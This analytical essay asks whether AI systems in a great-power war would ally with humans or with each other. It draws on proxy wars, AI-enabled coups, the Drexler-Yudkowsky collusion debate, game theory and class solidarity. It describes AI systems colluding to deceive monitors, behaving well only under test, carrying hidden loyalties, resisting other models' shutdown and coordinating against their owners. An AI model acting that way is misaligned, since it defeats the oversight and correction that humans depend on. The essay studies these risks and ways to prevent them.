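China is also building AI into its forces, under a doctrine its military calls "intelligentized" warfare. The US and Chinese governments have made some effort to keep people in charge. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes this as the first agreement of its kind between the two countries. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed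 up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). According to China's account of the talks, reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, then said both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how this would work.

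Bessent also said that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. His wording could still allow very little human oversight, because he did not define "major" or say how closely a person would have to examine each decision. A person could be "involved" just by pressing a button when an AI system recommends it. In the same interview, Bessent argued that American companies had to keep their lead as a defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, so he evidently thinks of AI systems as belonging to one country or the other. Even so, the two governments' statements imply that rivals may have a common interest in keeping control of their own AI systems. In principle, humans on opposite sides could cooperate to keep that control, just as AI systems on opposite sides could cooperate against their owners.

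### What proxy wars suggest

Governments have long had trouble controlling the people who fight for them. Political scientists who study proxy wars, in which a state arms or pays someone else to fight, often use principal-agent theory, which began in economics. A principal hires an agent that is cheaper, more skilled or better placed. But the agent has its own aims and knows more than the principal about its own actions. The more their aims differ and the less the principal can see of what the agent does, the more the agent can drift from what the principal wanted.

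Idean Salehyan applied this to rebel groups in a 2010 article, *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations*. A government that backs foreign rebels avoids many of the burdens of fighting, but it gives up some control over the war. Sponsors can choose groups that share their aims, send people to watch them and threaten to cut off supplies. An AI company's equivalent precautions would be training, monitoring and the off switch.

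All three precautions failed in Congo in the 1990s. In 1996, Rwanda and Uganda assembled a rebel coalition to overthrow Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the country, then called Zaire. Laurent-Désiré Kabila became the coalition's leader. Rwanda mainly wanted to break up the militias responsible for the 1994 genocide, which were operating from refugee camps across the border, and its troops did much of the fighting. After Kabila took power in May 1997, a Rwandan officer, James Kabarebe, became chief of staff of the Congolese army.

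Despite this very close supervision, Kabila dismissed Kabarebe in July 1998 and told the Rwandan troops to go home. Within weeks Rwanda and Uganda were supporting a new rebellion, this time against him. Kabila survived because Angola, Zimbabwe and Namibia sent troops to help him, and he also armed some of the militias that Rwanda had invaded to destroy.

As president, Kabila had revenue from taxes and minerals, and other governments could treat him as an ally. His old sponsors controlled none of this. An AI system would similarly become harder to control once it had an income, computers that its owner could not reach or another backer. Kabila used his freedom to find new sponsors rather than try to unite Africa's other proxy forces against the states that paid them. The war continued between coalitions that each included Congolese and foreigners.

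A sponsor can learn more about an AI system than about a human proxy. An AI company can record everything its system does on the company's own machines, test it in thousands of invented situations and go back to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Rwanda could not test how Kabila would behave as president before putting him in power. But a capable AI system might recognize a test and behave well until it was over. All instances of a model also share any faults its training produced, so a whole army's AI systems might go wrong at about the same time, whereas human proxies tend to defect one at a time, for their own reasons.

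### When the AI system is loyal and the danger is human

If owners solved all these problems and AI systems did exactly what their principals told them, the principals could become the danger. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group seize a country. A coup today needs soldiers who will obey and officials who will keep working, and it can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems could do much of that work without refusing.

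*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three forms such a coup might take. Someone could turn an existing army's AI systems against the government. A private group could build its own AI-controlled force. An elected leader could also use AI to dismantle the checks on their power without using soldiers.

In some cases the loyalty would be open, as when a head of state insists that military AI systems obey them personally. It is harder to guard against a secret loyalty, where an AI system covertly serves a person or faction while appearing to serve its official principal. The head of an AI company might, for example, train a model to behave well in every test and to switch allegiance only in circumstances that the testers would not think to try. If the armed forces bought the model, they would be relying on a system loyal to the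 head of the company. The model might also pass the loyalty on to successors it helped to train.

The plotters would not need to control a whole army. *AI-enabled coups* notes that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening. Exclusive access to the best AI adds to the danger, because it helps whoever has it plan the coup and plant loyalties that nobody else's systems can detect.

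Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies audit their systems for secret loyalties and give several outside parties access to their most advanced models. They also suggest that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. Barak reaches a similar view in his 2026 essay. He thinks no party should have a monopoly on intelligence, and he rejects the idea that safety requires a government, a careful company or a well-meaning AI system to be in charge. Having several suppliers would make it harder for the head of one company to take control of an army. It would help less if the different suppliers' AI systems could collude. Spreading powerful models widely is also dangerous, because some of the people who get them will want to do harm.

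The argument about coups draws on the history of human coups and on what training could plausibly achieve, so it is difficult to say how likely a secretly loyal system is. But such systems could make it hard to tell who is fighting whom. Two hostile countries might buy AI systems from the same developer, whose chief executive has secretly made all of them loyal to him or her. If the systems in both armies then stopped obeying their governments and began to act together, nearly everyone would mistake the chief executive's coup for an uprising of AI systems against humans.

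### What the ties mean for the sides

If the ties stay strong, people choose the sides and AI systems fight for their owners. The winners could treat the losing side's AI systems as captured equipment and retrain or scrap them. Kokotajlo's prediction that AI systems would cut humans out of the settlement would not come true, because the AI systems would have no part in making it. But a ruler whose army and economy no longer needed human workers could still treat the population on both sides badly, and people could no longer resist effectively by refusing to cooperate.

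If AI systems were only weakly tied to their human principals, the opposing sides would still look the same from outside. Human leaders would still give the orders and sign the treaties, but their AI systems would decide what information reached them, which orders to carry out promptly and which to interpret loosely. Each government would have reason to worry about its own AI systems as well as the enemy's, but whichever one slowed down to check them might lose the war. Agreements like the one Bessent described could ease that problem if each government could verify that the other was complying, which is much harder with software than with missiles.

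An AI system that broke away from its human principal could still side with other humans. People own the chips and the power stations, so it would have a practical reason to look for a human backer, as Kabila looked to Angola and Zimbabwe. A lone runaway would also face many AI systems that still answered to their owners, who would probably send some of them after it. If many systems broke free together, perhaps because most armies had bought the same flawed model, they could make deals with each other and might need a human backer much less.

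## Would independent AI systems have reason to ally with each other instead of with humans?

An AI system that no longer answered to a human principal could choose its own allies. Barnett expects such systems to find human partners and end up on different sides. Others expect them to ally with each other. That argument depends on whether AI systems could offer one another better terms than humans could and trust one another to keep them, not on any fellow feeling among machines.

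### Drexler's proposal and Yudkowsky's reply

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, wants to get useful work out of very capable AI systems without trusting any of them. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, published in AI Prospects, describes an organization in which some AI systems compete to propose plans and others compete to find faults in them. People choose a plan, specialized systems carry it out in small steps, and other systems monitor the work. A proposer that slipped something dangerous into a plan would have to get it past critics that had no reason to protect the proposer, though the worry is that they would do so anyway.

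Yudkowsky thinks independent AI systems would have reason to ally with each other. When Drexler put his case to other researchers in 2022, Yudkowsky replied that if twenty entities much smarter than you can all do better by cooperating, it is presumptuous to imagine that you can get them to betray each other. Even if you set up the incentives so that betrayal looked like the best move for each system, all twenty would still see that betraying each other left them worse off, and they might find a way to cooperate that you had not thought of.

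Drexler answered that he had claimed only that some arrangements resist collusion. To dismiss the whole approach, he argued, a critic would need something close to a theorem showing that no arrangement could. Yudkowsky did not offer one. He accepted that some possible groups of superintelligences would fail to cooperate, and that fairly weak AI systems built with current methods might fail too. But he doubted that anyone could do enough with weak systems to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler thought people could use weak systems to design defenses and test them in simulated attacks, so that stronger systems would arrive in a world that was already hard to attack.

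Yudkowsky also objected that Drexler's scheme would have AI systems learn about minds and deception, because they would spend their time detecting each other's deceptions. He would rather build one system that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts to think about minds.

### Cooperating without trust

Yudkowsky suggested a way the twenty systems might cooperate. Each would simulate a range of the minds it might be dealing with, estimate how likely they were to cooperate, and cooperate if the estimate was high enough.

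The more humans can offer an AI system for reporting a plot, the more likely the other system must be to keep quiet before joining the plot makes sense. Suppose, for illustration, that two AI systems watch each other on behalf of a company. If both keep quiet about a plot, they escape and each gains 50. A system that reports the plot gets a reward of 10, and a system that keeps quiet while the other reports gets nothing. Keeping quiet is then the better bet if the other system is more than 20 percent likely to do the same, since 20 percent of 50 is 10.

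The company could raise the reward to 60 and give it only to whichever system reports first. Each system would then do better by reporting, whatever the other does. If the other keeps quiet, reporting brings 60 instead of 50. If the other reports, reporting brings an even chance of 60, while keeping quiet brings nothing. So both report and each gets 30 on average, although each would have had 50 if both had kept quiet. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

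Thane Ruthenis, an AI safety researcher, doubts that humans could offer such a reward. In *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*, Ruthenis compares humans' offer of a couple of extra paperclips today with the share of the galaxy that AI systems could offer each other.

Ruthenis also argues that superintelligences could avoid betraying each other in a true prisoner's dilemma. Reasoners become more alike as they improve, because they are reasoning about the same world and make fewer of the errors that set them apart. A superintelligence could therefore predict another by examining its own thinking. If it decided to betray the other, it would conclude that the other had decided the same, so its choice would effectively be between both betraying and both cooperating. This approach is called logical decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of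 a procedure that other agents also run. Slate Star Codex describes a related method for two parties that each have a detailed model of the other's mind. Each proposes a deal to its model, sees whether the model agrees, and acts accordingly, without needing to trust or talk to the other party.

To explain why humans would be left out, Ruthenis imagines two criminals who know each other so well that they invent the same alibi in separate interviews. A third suspect, whom they barely know, invents a different one and looks like the liar. The other two have nothing against him but could not guess what he would say. Yudkowsky adds that people who could predict a superintelligence that well could negotiate safely with just one, so they would not need to play several off against each other.

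Yudkowsky's best-known example comes from a list of dangers on the website of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. An AI system that secretly wants to fill the universe with staples is designing microscopic machines for humans, and another that secretly wants paperclips checks the designs. The designer doesn't know what the checker wants, but it could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approved the designs. A checker that could verify this commitment would have reason to accept. Yudkowsky also gives a version that needs less decision theory, in which the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in the design. The checker can see, though no human can, that the new system would divide the universe between the designer and the checker.

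These arguments show more about how superintelligences would reason than about what they would know. AI systems with different goals, owners and information could be quite unsure of each other, just as two perfect poker players reason in the same way but cannot see each other's cards. In the example with the reward of 60, keeping quiet is the better choice only if each system is more than 75 percent sure that the other will make the same choice it does. Two copies of one model in similar circumstances might easily be that sure, but it is much less obvious that an American system and a Chinese one would be after spending a war trying to deceive each other.

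### Reading code and merging goals

AI systems could be more certain of each other's intentions if they could examine each other's weights, which can be read directly, unlike a person's thoughts. But inferring intentions from hundreds of billions of numbers is difficult, even for an AI model. An AI system would also need access to the weights. Rival owners guard their weights and would not knowingly let an enemy's system examine them, while each owner can examine its own model as closely as its tools allow. For now, humans are therefore better placed to inspect their own AI systems than those systems are to inspect each other. That could change if AI systems became much better at this kind of analysis and could also steal or exchange their weights.

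Dai's idea that AI systems might merge requires even more openness. In Ruthenis's account, each system would first write down its own goals exactly. The two could then build a successor that maximizes wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂, where U₁ and U₂ measure how well an outcome serves each system and the weight w reflects their relative bargaining strength. They could not build it while humans were watching, but expecting a fair division later would give them a reason to cooperate now. Humans could not join, because in this scenario nobody has worked out how to write down human goals or how to check whether an AI system shares them. A superintelligence could explain how to do this, but doing so would only add another party it had to share with.

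The two systems would still have to agree on w. Disputes over how to divide the gains wreck many human agreements, and cleverer negotiators are better at bluffing. AI systems trained with today's methods may not have goals exact enough to write down, and each system would be tempted to tamper with the successor while building it. Ruthenis concedes this last problem but replies that humans sometimes negotiate treaties despite similar ones. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the merger look much more like ordinary diplomacy, which often fails.

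### Who gets to the negotiating table

Ruthenis considers these mechanisms plausible but unnecessary for AI systems to ally with each other. Oligarchs who hate each other still exploit a country's poor together, and rival colonizers did something similar. Ruthenis thinks the powerful can do this because they can communicate with each other much faster and more fully than they can with the weak, or than the weak can with one another.

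Ruthenis illustrates this with a story about a clever man whose tribe meets two rival industrial nations. He offers to lead one nation to valuable resources and the other into a trap, in exchange for protection. The offer is good, and the nation takes it seriously. But before its diplomats next meet him, they meet their rivals many times. To score a point in some other argument, they hint that he is hostile to the rivals, who grow suspicious and make a counter-offer while he isn't there to improve his own. In the end the two nations settle at his tribe's expense, although each had disliked the other far more than it disliked him.

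AI systems could be much better than people at communicating with each other. Bayesian Investor guesses in *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) that they would exchange parts of their internal representations directly, instead of reducing a complicated concept to a word. They would also reply much faster, so it would be worthwhile for them to negotiate over matters too small for people to bother with.

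Good communication probably explains the terms of a settlement better than it explains who fights whom. The European governments of 1914 could talk to each other easily and still went to war. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI, made a similar objection in a comment on Ruthenis's post, stressing how much colonizers had fought each other. Ruthenis asked how often this left the colonized better off. Cannell replied that outcomes varied greatly and that the choice of ally seemed to matter, citing the Cherokees, who did much better than the Pequots. The example is weak, because the United States drove most of the Cherokees from their land in the 1830s.

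Humans also control many of the channels through which AI systems could negotiate. Another commenter pointed out that companies often run software so that it keeps no record of earlier requests. An AI system run this way might assess a hospital patient's treatment and, milliseconds later, a building's stability, without remembering the patient or knowing who had asked. It would have little opportunity to conspire. But AI agents need some memory to pursue a goal over many steps, so this protection is weakest for the systems that would matter most in a war.

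### The shared threat of shutdown

AI systems with nothing else in common might all have reason to treat humans as a threat, because humans can switch them off. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports an experiment in which models tried to prevent the shutdown of other models. The theoretical question is whether the threat of shutdown gives systems with conflicting goals enough reason to cooperate.

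Cannell argued in the 2022 exchange that independent AI systems would have no more reason to ally with each other than with humans. AI systems with unrelated long-term goals would each want control of everything, so one system's gain would be another's loss. Any alliance between them would last only until one was strong enough to overpower the other. Humans would be just another player with different goals. In a contest between two AI systems and humanity, he thought that, before knowing any details, one AI system was as likely to ally with humans against the other as both were to ally against humans. Expecting AI systems to side with each other requires further assumptions about how they differ from people.

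Another participant objected that the two AI systems are not complete opponents. In a constant-sum contest, where the players' gains add up to the same total however it ends, each system would want to prevent its rival's victory as much as it wanted its own. It would therefore be indifferent between flipping a coin for the universe and having humans shut both systems down. But a system that simply wants paperclips would much prefer the coin flip, which gives it a 50% chance of getting everything, whereas shutdown gives it nothing. The system that wants staples would too, so both would gain by dealing with the humans first. Yudkowsky endorsed this reply and thought that only AI systems with almost exactly opposite goals would lack a reason to cooperate.

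Cannell conceded the arithmetic but thought it left out humans, who would win control of the universe if they shut down both AI systems. He is right that counting humans restores the symmetry among the three players. But his claim that AI systems would have no reason to cooperate still fails, because even in a constant-sum game with three players, any two can gain at the expense of the third. The threat of shutdown gives AI systems a reason to ally with each other, but a powerful enemy AI system could give each of them just as good a reason to ally with humans.

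However, humans can shut an AI system down, or restore it to an earlier state and try again, so it might prefer an ally without that power. *The Artificial Self* points out that such a system cannot negotiate as a human can, because any resistance gives the other party information to use against a past version of the system. Humans could make themselves more attractive allies by giving up some of this power. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib proposes letting capable AI systems make contracts, own property and bring legal claims, so that they would benefit from peace with humans.

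### Partly aligned systems

Cannell also argued that twenty AI systems would probably not all be indifferent to people. Some would be at least partly aligned with human interests and could form a coalition around what they had in common. The rest would form a rival coalition purely out of necessity. He compared the two coalitions to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War.

He thought that the mistakes in the partly aligned systems might even cancel out. If one AI system aims to preserve humans but abolish pleasure, and another aims to preserve humans and increase their pleasure, the natural compromise is to preserve humans and leave pleasure alone. This reasoning works only if the systems have different faults. If every developer trained its models in a similar way and made a similar mistake, a coalition would preserve that mistake.

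A skeptic replied that he still pictured the twenty systems killing everyone and dividing up the universe, though he might now like a small part of what they built. Another objected to the history because the Soviet Union, which was not a democracy, did much of the fighting against Germany. This objection weakens Cannell's claim that shared values decide who wins, but it helps the case for mixed coalitions. The Western Allies and the Soviet Union had very different aims and fought together because they had the same enemy.

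### How to make collusion harder

Drexler lists conditions that make collusion difficult even for superintelligences that are entirely selfish and don't dislike each other. A plot is harder to organize if it needs many participants and any one of them can ruin it. It is harder still if the participants have different histories and opposed tasks, can communicate only through narrow channels, make single decisions instead of dealing with each other repeatedly, and know little about their situation. Drexler argues that developers have practical reasons to build AI systems this way anyway. For example, a company that wants reliable answers will ask several different models and use several different critics.

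A plot can be much less likely to stay secret when it depends on many AI systems that decide independently. Suppose a plot needs twenty AI systems to keep quiet, and each is 95 percent likely to do so. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty keep quiet is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance is still 95 percent.

For this reason, copies of the same model are the hardest case for Drexler. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes from one incident that when one instance of a model goes wrong in a particular situation, other instances are likely to do the same. It recommends using a different model as the monitor, ideally from another family. Drexler accepted in 2022 that copies might collude. He suggested treating their answers as coming from a single source, denying them a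 shared clock so they could not coordinate the timing of their actions, and rerunning them from saved states to see what else they might have done.

Having many AI systems also protects much less against a plot that does not need all of them. A mutiny by twenty armed systems might succeed with only twelve, whereas a conspiracy to slip a flaw past twenty critics fails if one critic speaks up. One commenter noted that dictators keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large circle can more easily gather enough supporters for a coup.

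Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, consider how to adapt other tools from human law to groups of AI systems, including penalties, auditing and leniency for whistleblowers. Leniency, like the company's reward of 60 for the first system to report, gives members of a plot a reason to expose it. But penalties and leniency depend on knowing whom to punish or forgive. That is harder with AI systems, because people can easily copy or modify them, and it may be impossible to say which system started a plot that emerged from the behavior of many. Idowu and colleagues also warn that AI systems may learn to evade detection, and that it is hard to tell harmful collusion from cooperation that the systems' owners want.

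The main limitation of Drexler's conditions is that somebody has to impose them. A company can impose them inside its own organization, but in a war between two countries, neither government controls how the other's AI systems communicate or what they know. Each government can still restrict its own systems' contact with the enemy, and both would have strong reasons to.

### Coordination as a matter of degree

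Barnett thinks people who predict an AI coup tend to treat "a billion copies of GPT-7" as a single agent. Human plotters have to recruit one another without getting caught, act at the same time and hold on to power afterward. He expects AI systems to face similar difficulties, even though he also expects them to become far more capable than people and eventually hold most of the world's wealth and power.

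Barnett thinks AI systems' ability to coordinate will probably grow gradually and differ from one system to another. He expects humans to hand over control of the world when AI systems coordinate only modestly better than people do. If so, humans will never have to govern a world that contains a perfectly united group of AI systems. He also thinks gradual growth will give people warning, so that they can pull back if better coordination becomes too harmful. Competition between armies or companies makes it doubtful that they would pull back.

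Kokotajlo wrote in *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk* that even with merely human-level coordination, AI systems would more likely than not stage a coup once they had a high probability of success, since people have carried out coups. He expects AI systems to become better than people at coordinating anyway, because humans are probably nowhere near the best possible cooperators and have improved over history. He granted that developers might prevent this by training AI systems to coordinate badly or rewarding them strongly for betraying each other, but he did not think that would happen by default. At present, according to Anthropic, AI agents work well together when one treats another as a tool, but have trouble when they must deal with each other as lasting peers with their own goals.

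Barnett has also questioned whether copies of the same model would automatically unite. Their goals might be indexical, meaning that they refer to whoever has them. If identical twins each want to be rich, each wants wealth for a different person. Similarly, two copies that each want to keep running could compete for the same chips. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, also expects many misaligned systems either to care about themselves or to be unsure what they would value on reflection. A system that is unsure of its values could not be certain that other AI systems would end up with the same goals. One reader replied that a system can be unsure of its own values without doubting that another system shares them. For example, two copies could both be unsure and still expect to reach the same conclusion.

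### An illustration with three players

A made-up example shows how much the choice of ally depends on these assumptions. Two AI systems and a united humanity compete for a prize worth 100. Any two of them can defeat the third, but the winners lose 10 in total in the war. If the winners split the remaining 90 equally, each gets 45, whichever partner it chose. All three possible alliances are therefore equally attractive, which is Cannell's starting point.

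Now suppose that AI-1 thinks AI-2 has a 0.9 chance of keeping its word and a 0.1 chance of taking everything. The alliance is then worth 0.9 × 45, or 40.5, to AI-1. Humans could make up for being much less reliable by asking for a smaller share. If they want only 10, AI-1 keeps 80, and they are the better partner as long as their chance of keeping the pact is above 40.5 ÷ 80, or about 0.51.

AI-2 can also ask for less, since a small share is better than none. If it too asks for only 10, its offer is worth 0.9 × 80, or 72. Humans who were 80 percent reliable could then match that offer only by fighting without asking for any share, because 0.8 × 90 is also 72.

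Whatever the three players in this game agree to, some pair could gain by attacking the third. To prevent this, an agreement would have to give every pair at least the 90 that they could win by attacking. Each player belongs to two of the three pairs, so the players would need a total of 135 (three times 90, divided by two), but there is only 100 to share even if nobody fights. An equal split becomes stable only if war would destroy at least a third of the prize. Wars that destroy little therefore favor constant changes of alliance, while very destructive wars favor peace, whichever players are human.

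Changes in relative strength affect humans' importance more abruptly. Suppose an alliance needs more than 50 units of strength to win, and the two AI systems have 45 each while humans have 10. Humans are then as important as either AI system, because no player can win alone but any two can win together. If the strengths are instead 52, 38 and 10, AI-1 wins alone, and humans and AI-2 can't change the outcome even together, because they have only 48 units between them. In general, humans matter as long as the gap in strength between the two AI systems is smaller than humans' own strength.

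With more AI systems, Yudkowsky's alliance of twenty would need something besides strength to hold it together and keep humans out. Suppose that twenty AI systems have 4.5 units of strength each and humans again have 10. If all twenty joined forces against humans, they would get only 4.5 each. Twelve could win by themselves and get 7.5 each. Nine could win with human help and, after giving the humans 10, keep almost 8.9 each.

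Yudkowsky and Ruthenis dispute the figures for reliability, which would give AI-1 a reason to prefer AI-2 as an ally. They think that superintelligences could trust each other almost completely, while humans could never tell whether AI-1 really intended to give them their 10. That would exclude humans from the final settlement, but it might not keep them out of the war, because AI-1 could gain more from an ally it can cheat than from one it has to share with. Drexler disputes that AI-1 and AI-2 could reach an agreement at all if people had designed the systems around them to prevent it. Cannell would add that a partly aligned AI-1 does not regard the human share as a loss. If it valued humanity's gains half as much as its own, an equal split with humans would be worth 67.5 to it, compared with 45 for an equal split with AI-2.

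Barnett rejects the idea of a single prize that someone seizes once and for all. He expects most gains to come from continuing trade under laws that make war a poor choice, which would matter only if AI systems kept respecting those laws. Kokotajlo objects that the strengths will not stay fixed. As AI systems grow, humanity's 10 units become 5 and then 1, and an ever smaller gap between AI-1 and AI-2 is enough to make human help worthless. He also asks who "gets voted off the island next" after an alliance wins. If AI-1 and humans defeat AI-2 in the example, AI-1 still has 45 units of strength, and humans, its only remaining rival, have 10.

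## Would AI systems act as a class with a shared identity?

An alliance of interest lasts only while its members benefit from it. Solidarity means siding with others because they are one's own kind, and it can last even when someone offers more for switching sides. A miner who strikes because he expects higher wages is in an alliance of interest with the other strikers. If his employer privately offers him double pay to come back and he still refuses, he is showing solidarity. AI systems with that kind of loyalty could form a bloc even where the bargains that Yudkowsky and Ruthenis describe would fail, because humans could not win any of them over with a better offer.

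### How a category becomes a class

Karl Marx distinguished sharing a position from acting on it together. In *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), he wrote that industry had given masses of workers a common situation and common interests. That made them a class in relation to their employers, but not yet a class "for itself", which they would become by organizing and fighting together. In 1852 he described the French peasantry as a group that had failed to take this step. Millions of families farmed small plots in nearly identical conditions, but each fed itself and had little contact with the others. He expected factory workers to organize more successfully because they met every day and quarreled with the same employer.

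Later social scientists have studied what leads a category of people to act as a group. They are more likely to do so if whatever happens to one member tends to happen to all, if members can talk to each other and punish those who break ranks, and if they face an opponent they can all recognize.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why punishment matters so much. If all members of a group will enjoy what it wins, whether or not they helped, self-interested members will leave the work to others, or "free ride". Suppose that 1,000 AI systems work for one company, and that a strike could win them freedom from retraining, which each values at 100. Each striker raises the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point and runs a risk of deletion equivalent to a loss of 5. Each system would therefore gain 0.1 and lose 5 by joining, so they all keep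 working. Yet if all 1,000 went on strike, each would come out 95 ahead. Olson thought Marx had overlooked this problem. Unions got around it with closed shops, picket lines and benefits for members only.

Even a well-organized group may not act together in a conflict if other loyalties divide it. Political scientists call the dividing lines in a society cleavages, and two cleavages cross-cut when, for example, people of the same class often differ in religion. Joshua Gubler and Joel Selway found in 2012 that civil war was on average nearly twelve times less likely to begin in countries where class, region and religion cut across ethnicity. Group size also matters. Daniel Posner showed in 2004 that Chewas and Tumbukas, two peoples who live on both sides of the border between Malawi and Zambia, are political rivals in Malawi and allies in Zambia. Each group is large enough to be worth mobilizing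 in Malawi's national politics but too small in Zambia's.

### August 1914

Europe's socialist parties met most of these conditions. They belonged to the Second International, a federation founded in 1889, and they shared a doctrine and held regular congresses. At Stuttgart in 1907 they pledged to do all they could to prevent war and, if one broke out anyway, to use the crisis to hasten the end of capitalism. Congresses in 1910 and 1912 repeated the pledge, according to International Viewpoint's *100 years ago*, a socialist account. But the parties never agreed on how to carry it out, and the 1910 congress put off a decision on a proposed general strike against war.

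The International's strongest member was the Social Democratic Party of Germany (SPD), which had won about a third of the vote in 1912 and was the largest party in the Reichstag, the German parliament. In late July 1914, hundreds of thousands of people joined protests its leaders had called against the approaching war. The International's leaders met in Brussels on July 29 but decided little except to hold their next congress early. On August 1, the day Germany declared war on Russia, an SPD envoy arrived in Paris to discuss with French socialists how both parties would vote on war funding, but they did not reach an agreement.

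On August 3 the SPD's members of parliament voted 78 to 14 among themselves to approve the war loans. The next day the party voted for them unanimously in the Reichstag, because party discipline bound the minority. Hugo Haase, who had argued against the loans, read out the statement of support. French socialists backed their own government's war funding the same day. The socialist parties in most other warring countries did the same, but those in Serbia and Russia refused.

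1914-1918-online's *Social Democratic Party of Germany* attributes the vote to a belief that the war against tsarist Russia was defensive and a hope of winning political rights in return. International Viewpoint stresses government pressure. Governments used their influence over newspapers to present the war as self-defense, and a party that resisted would have been outlawed and lost its offices and presses. Smaldone, in *August 1914 and World War I*, explains the vote by the strength of nationalism, which was much greater than most socialists had expected. Mulholland (2015), in *‘Marxists of Strict Observance’?*, examined what the International had said about war in earlier decades and found the parties' decisions understandable, although historians have often called the vote a sudden betrayal.

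The case is good evidence that a shared position and years of promises do not guarantee solidarity, even among people with strong organizations, but it is weaker evidence about AI systems. German workers who went on strike while French and Russian workers kept fighting would have helped an invading army, and they could not be sure the others would strike too. Copies of one AI model could be more confident about what copies on the other side would do. Workers also had families, hometowns and a native language to tie them to their countries, and AI systems have none of these.

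The truce between German workers and their government eventually broke down. The SPD split in 1917, and in 1918 strikes and a naval mutiny helped bring down the monarchy. Russian workers and soldiers had already overthrown theirs. These revolts came after years of hunger and heavy losses, and in each case people rebelled against their own government. AI systems that followed the same course would begin a war on their owners' sides and later turn against them, with each army's systems rebelling separately.

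### Do AI systems meet the conditions?

All AI systems have the same legal status, as property, but owners retrain or delete them one at a time, and one model often gains from another's loss. *AI Rights for Human Safety* points out that a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The replacement gets the old system's chips, much as a strikebreaker gets a striker's job. An order to shut down every advanced AI system at once would give them a common fate that ordinary commerce does not.

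Many instances of today's chatbots resemble Marx's peasants, because each handles its own conversation and has no contact with the others. AI agents that work in teams and leave notes for each other are more like his factory workers, although their owners can read the notes.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, suggests that AI systems could launch cyberattacks to punish those that refused to cooperate. He imagines collective action starting with strikes at companies that employ AI systems, then growing to include joint research, voting, a police force and eventually taxes. Each step would make the next one easier, but the early ones are hard. Punishing a strikebreaker is risky and benefits all the strikers, so each would rather leave it to another. The strikebreaker's owner would also defend it.

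Copies of the same model could escape Olson's problem by the reasoning Ruthenis applies to superintelligences. If all 1,000 systems in the example always decided alike, each would choose the strike. They could also escape it if they cared about the same result in the world instead of their own fates. Each would then count the gains of all 1,000 systems as its own, so joining would be worth 100 instead of 0.1.

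This kind of unity would probably not extend to all AI systems. Instances of one model share a name, a character and perhaps goals, so they might side with each other even if opposing armies used them. They would have much less in common with models from other makers. Posner's finding suggests that a wider identity might be useful to several weaker models, but less so to a model that ran on most of the world's chips, which would hardly need other AI systems.

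Models from different makers learn from much of the same human writing. It includes stories about robot uprisings and workers' solidarity, but also about patriotism, professional duty and loyalty to friends. This shared background does not single out other AI systems as the group a model belongs to. Experiments can test whether models favor one another anyway.

Daily work with humans might matter more than any of this. Simone de Beauvoir asked in *The Second Sex* (1949) why women had not united as workers had, although law and custom subordinated them almost everywhere. She answered that women lived scattered among men, and that home and income tied them more closely to particular men than to other women. An AI system that had run a hospital with the same doctors for years might likewise have closer ties to them than to other AI systems. Those ties would weaken if companies automated whole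 departments and AI systems dealt mostly with each other.

An AI system's most obvious opponent also depends on the circumstances. In peacetime it might be the owner who can switch it off, but in a war it would more likely be the enemy.

### The "othering" charge and the Neanderthals

Hanson argues that much of the fear of AI is a general fear of difference, set off when people hear that AI systems may become very different and very capable. He considers "hate" and "intolerance" fair words for it. *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* (Carlsmith, 2024) reconstructs his argument. People who worry about AI expect AI systems to be more likely than future humans to kill, steal and overthrow governments, and to leave behind a worthless future. Hanson rejects both expectations. He thinks AI systems will resemble people because they will have to fit into human jobs and live under human laws, and that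 the values of future humans will drift far from today's even without AI. On this view, the extra fear of AI is just partiality towards one's own group.

Carlsmith, a philosopher, takes the point about drifting values seriously and is uneasy about trying to control what future beings will value. But he argues that it is reasonable to fear someone different if the difference is that they like to murder. He also defends writers such as Yudkowsky, who generally care about the welfare of AI systems and do not mind that AI minds run on silicon. He thinks Hanson is too quick to assume that AI systems would have humanlike values if they fit into the economy. He also thinks Hanson takes for granted that laws would still restrain AI systems once they held most of the hard power.

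Barnett commented under the essay that Carlsmith had missed part of the charge, which is that people imagine AI systems as all alike and so on the same side. He wrote that smart people could in principle band together and defeat everyone else, but they do not because they have little class consciousness and want different things. He expects the same of AI systems. An AI system trained to catch others lying would then have no strong reason to join in the lie, because it would not think of itself as "an AI" fighting "the humans".

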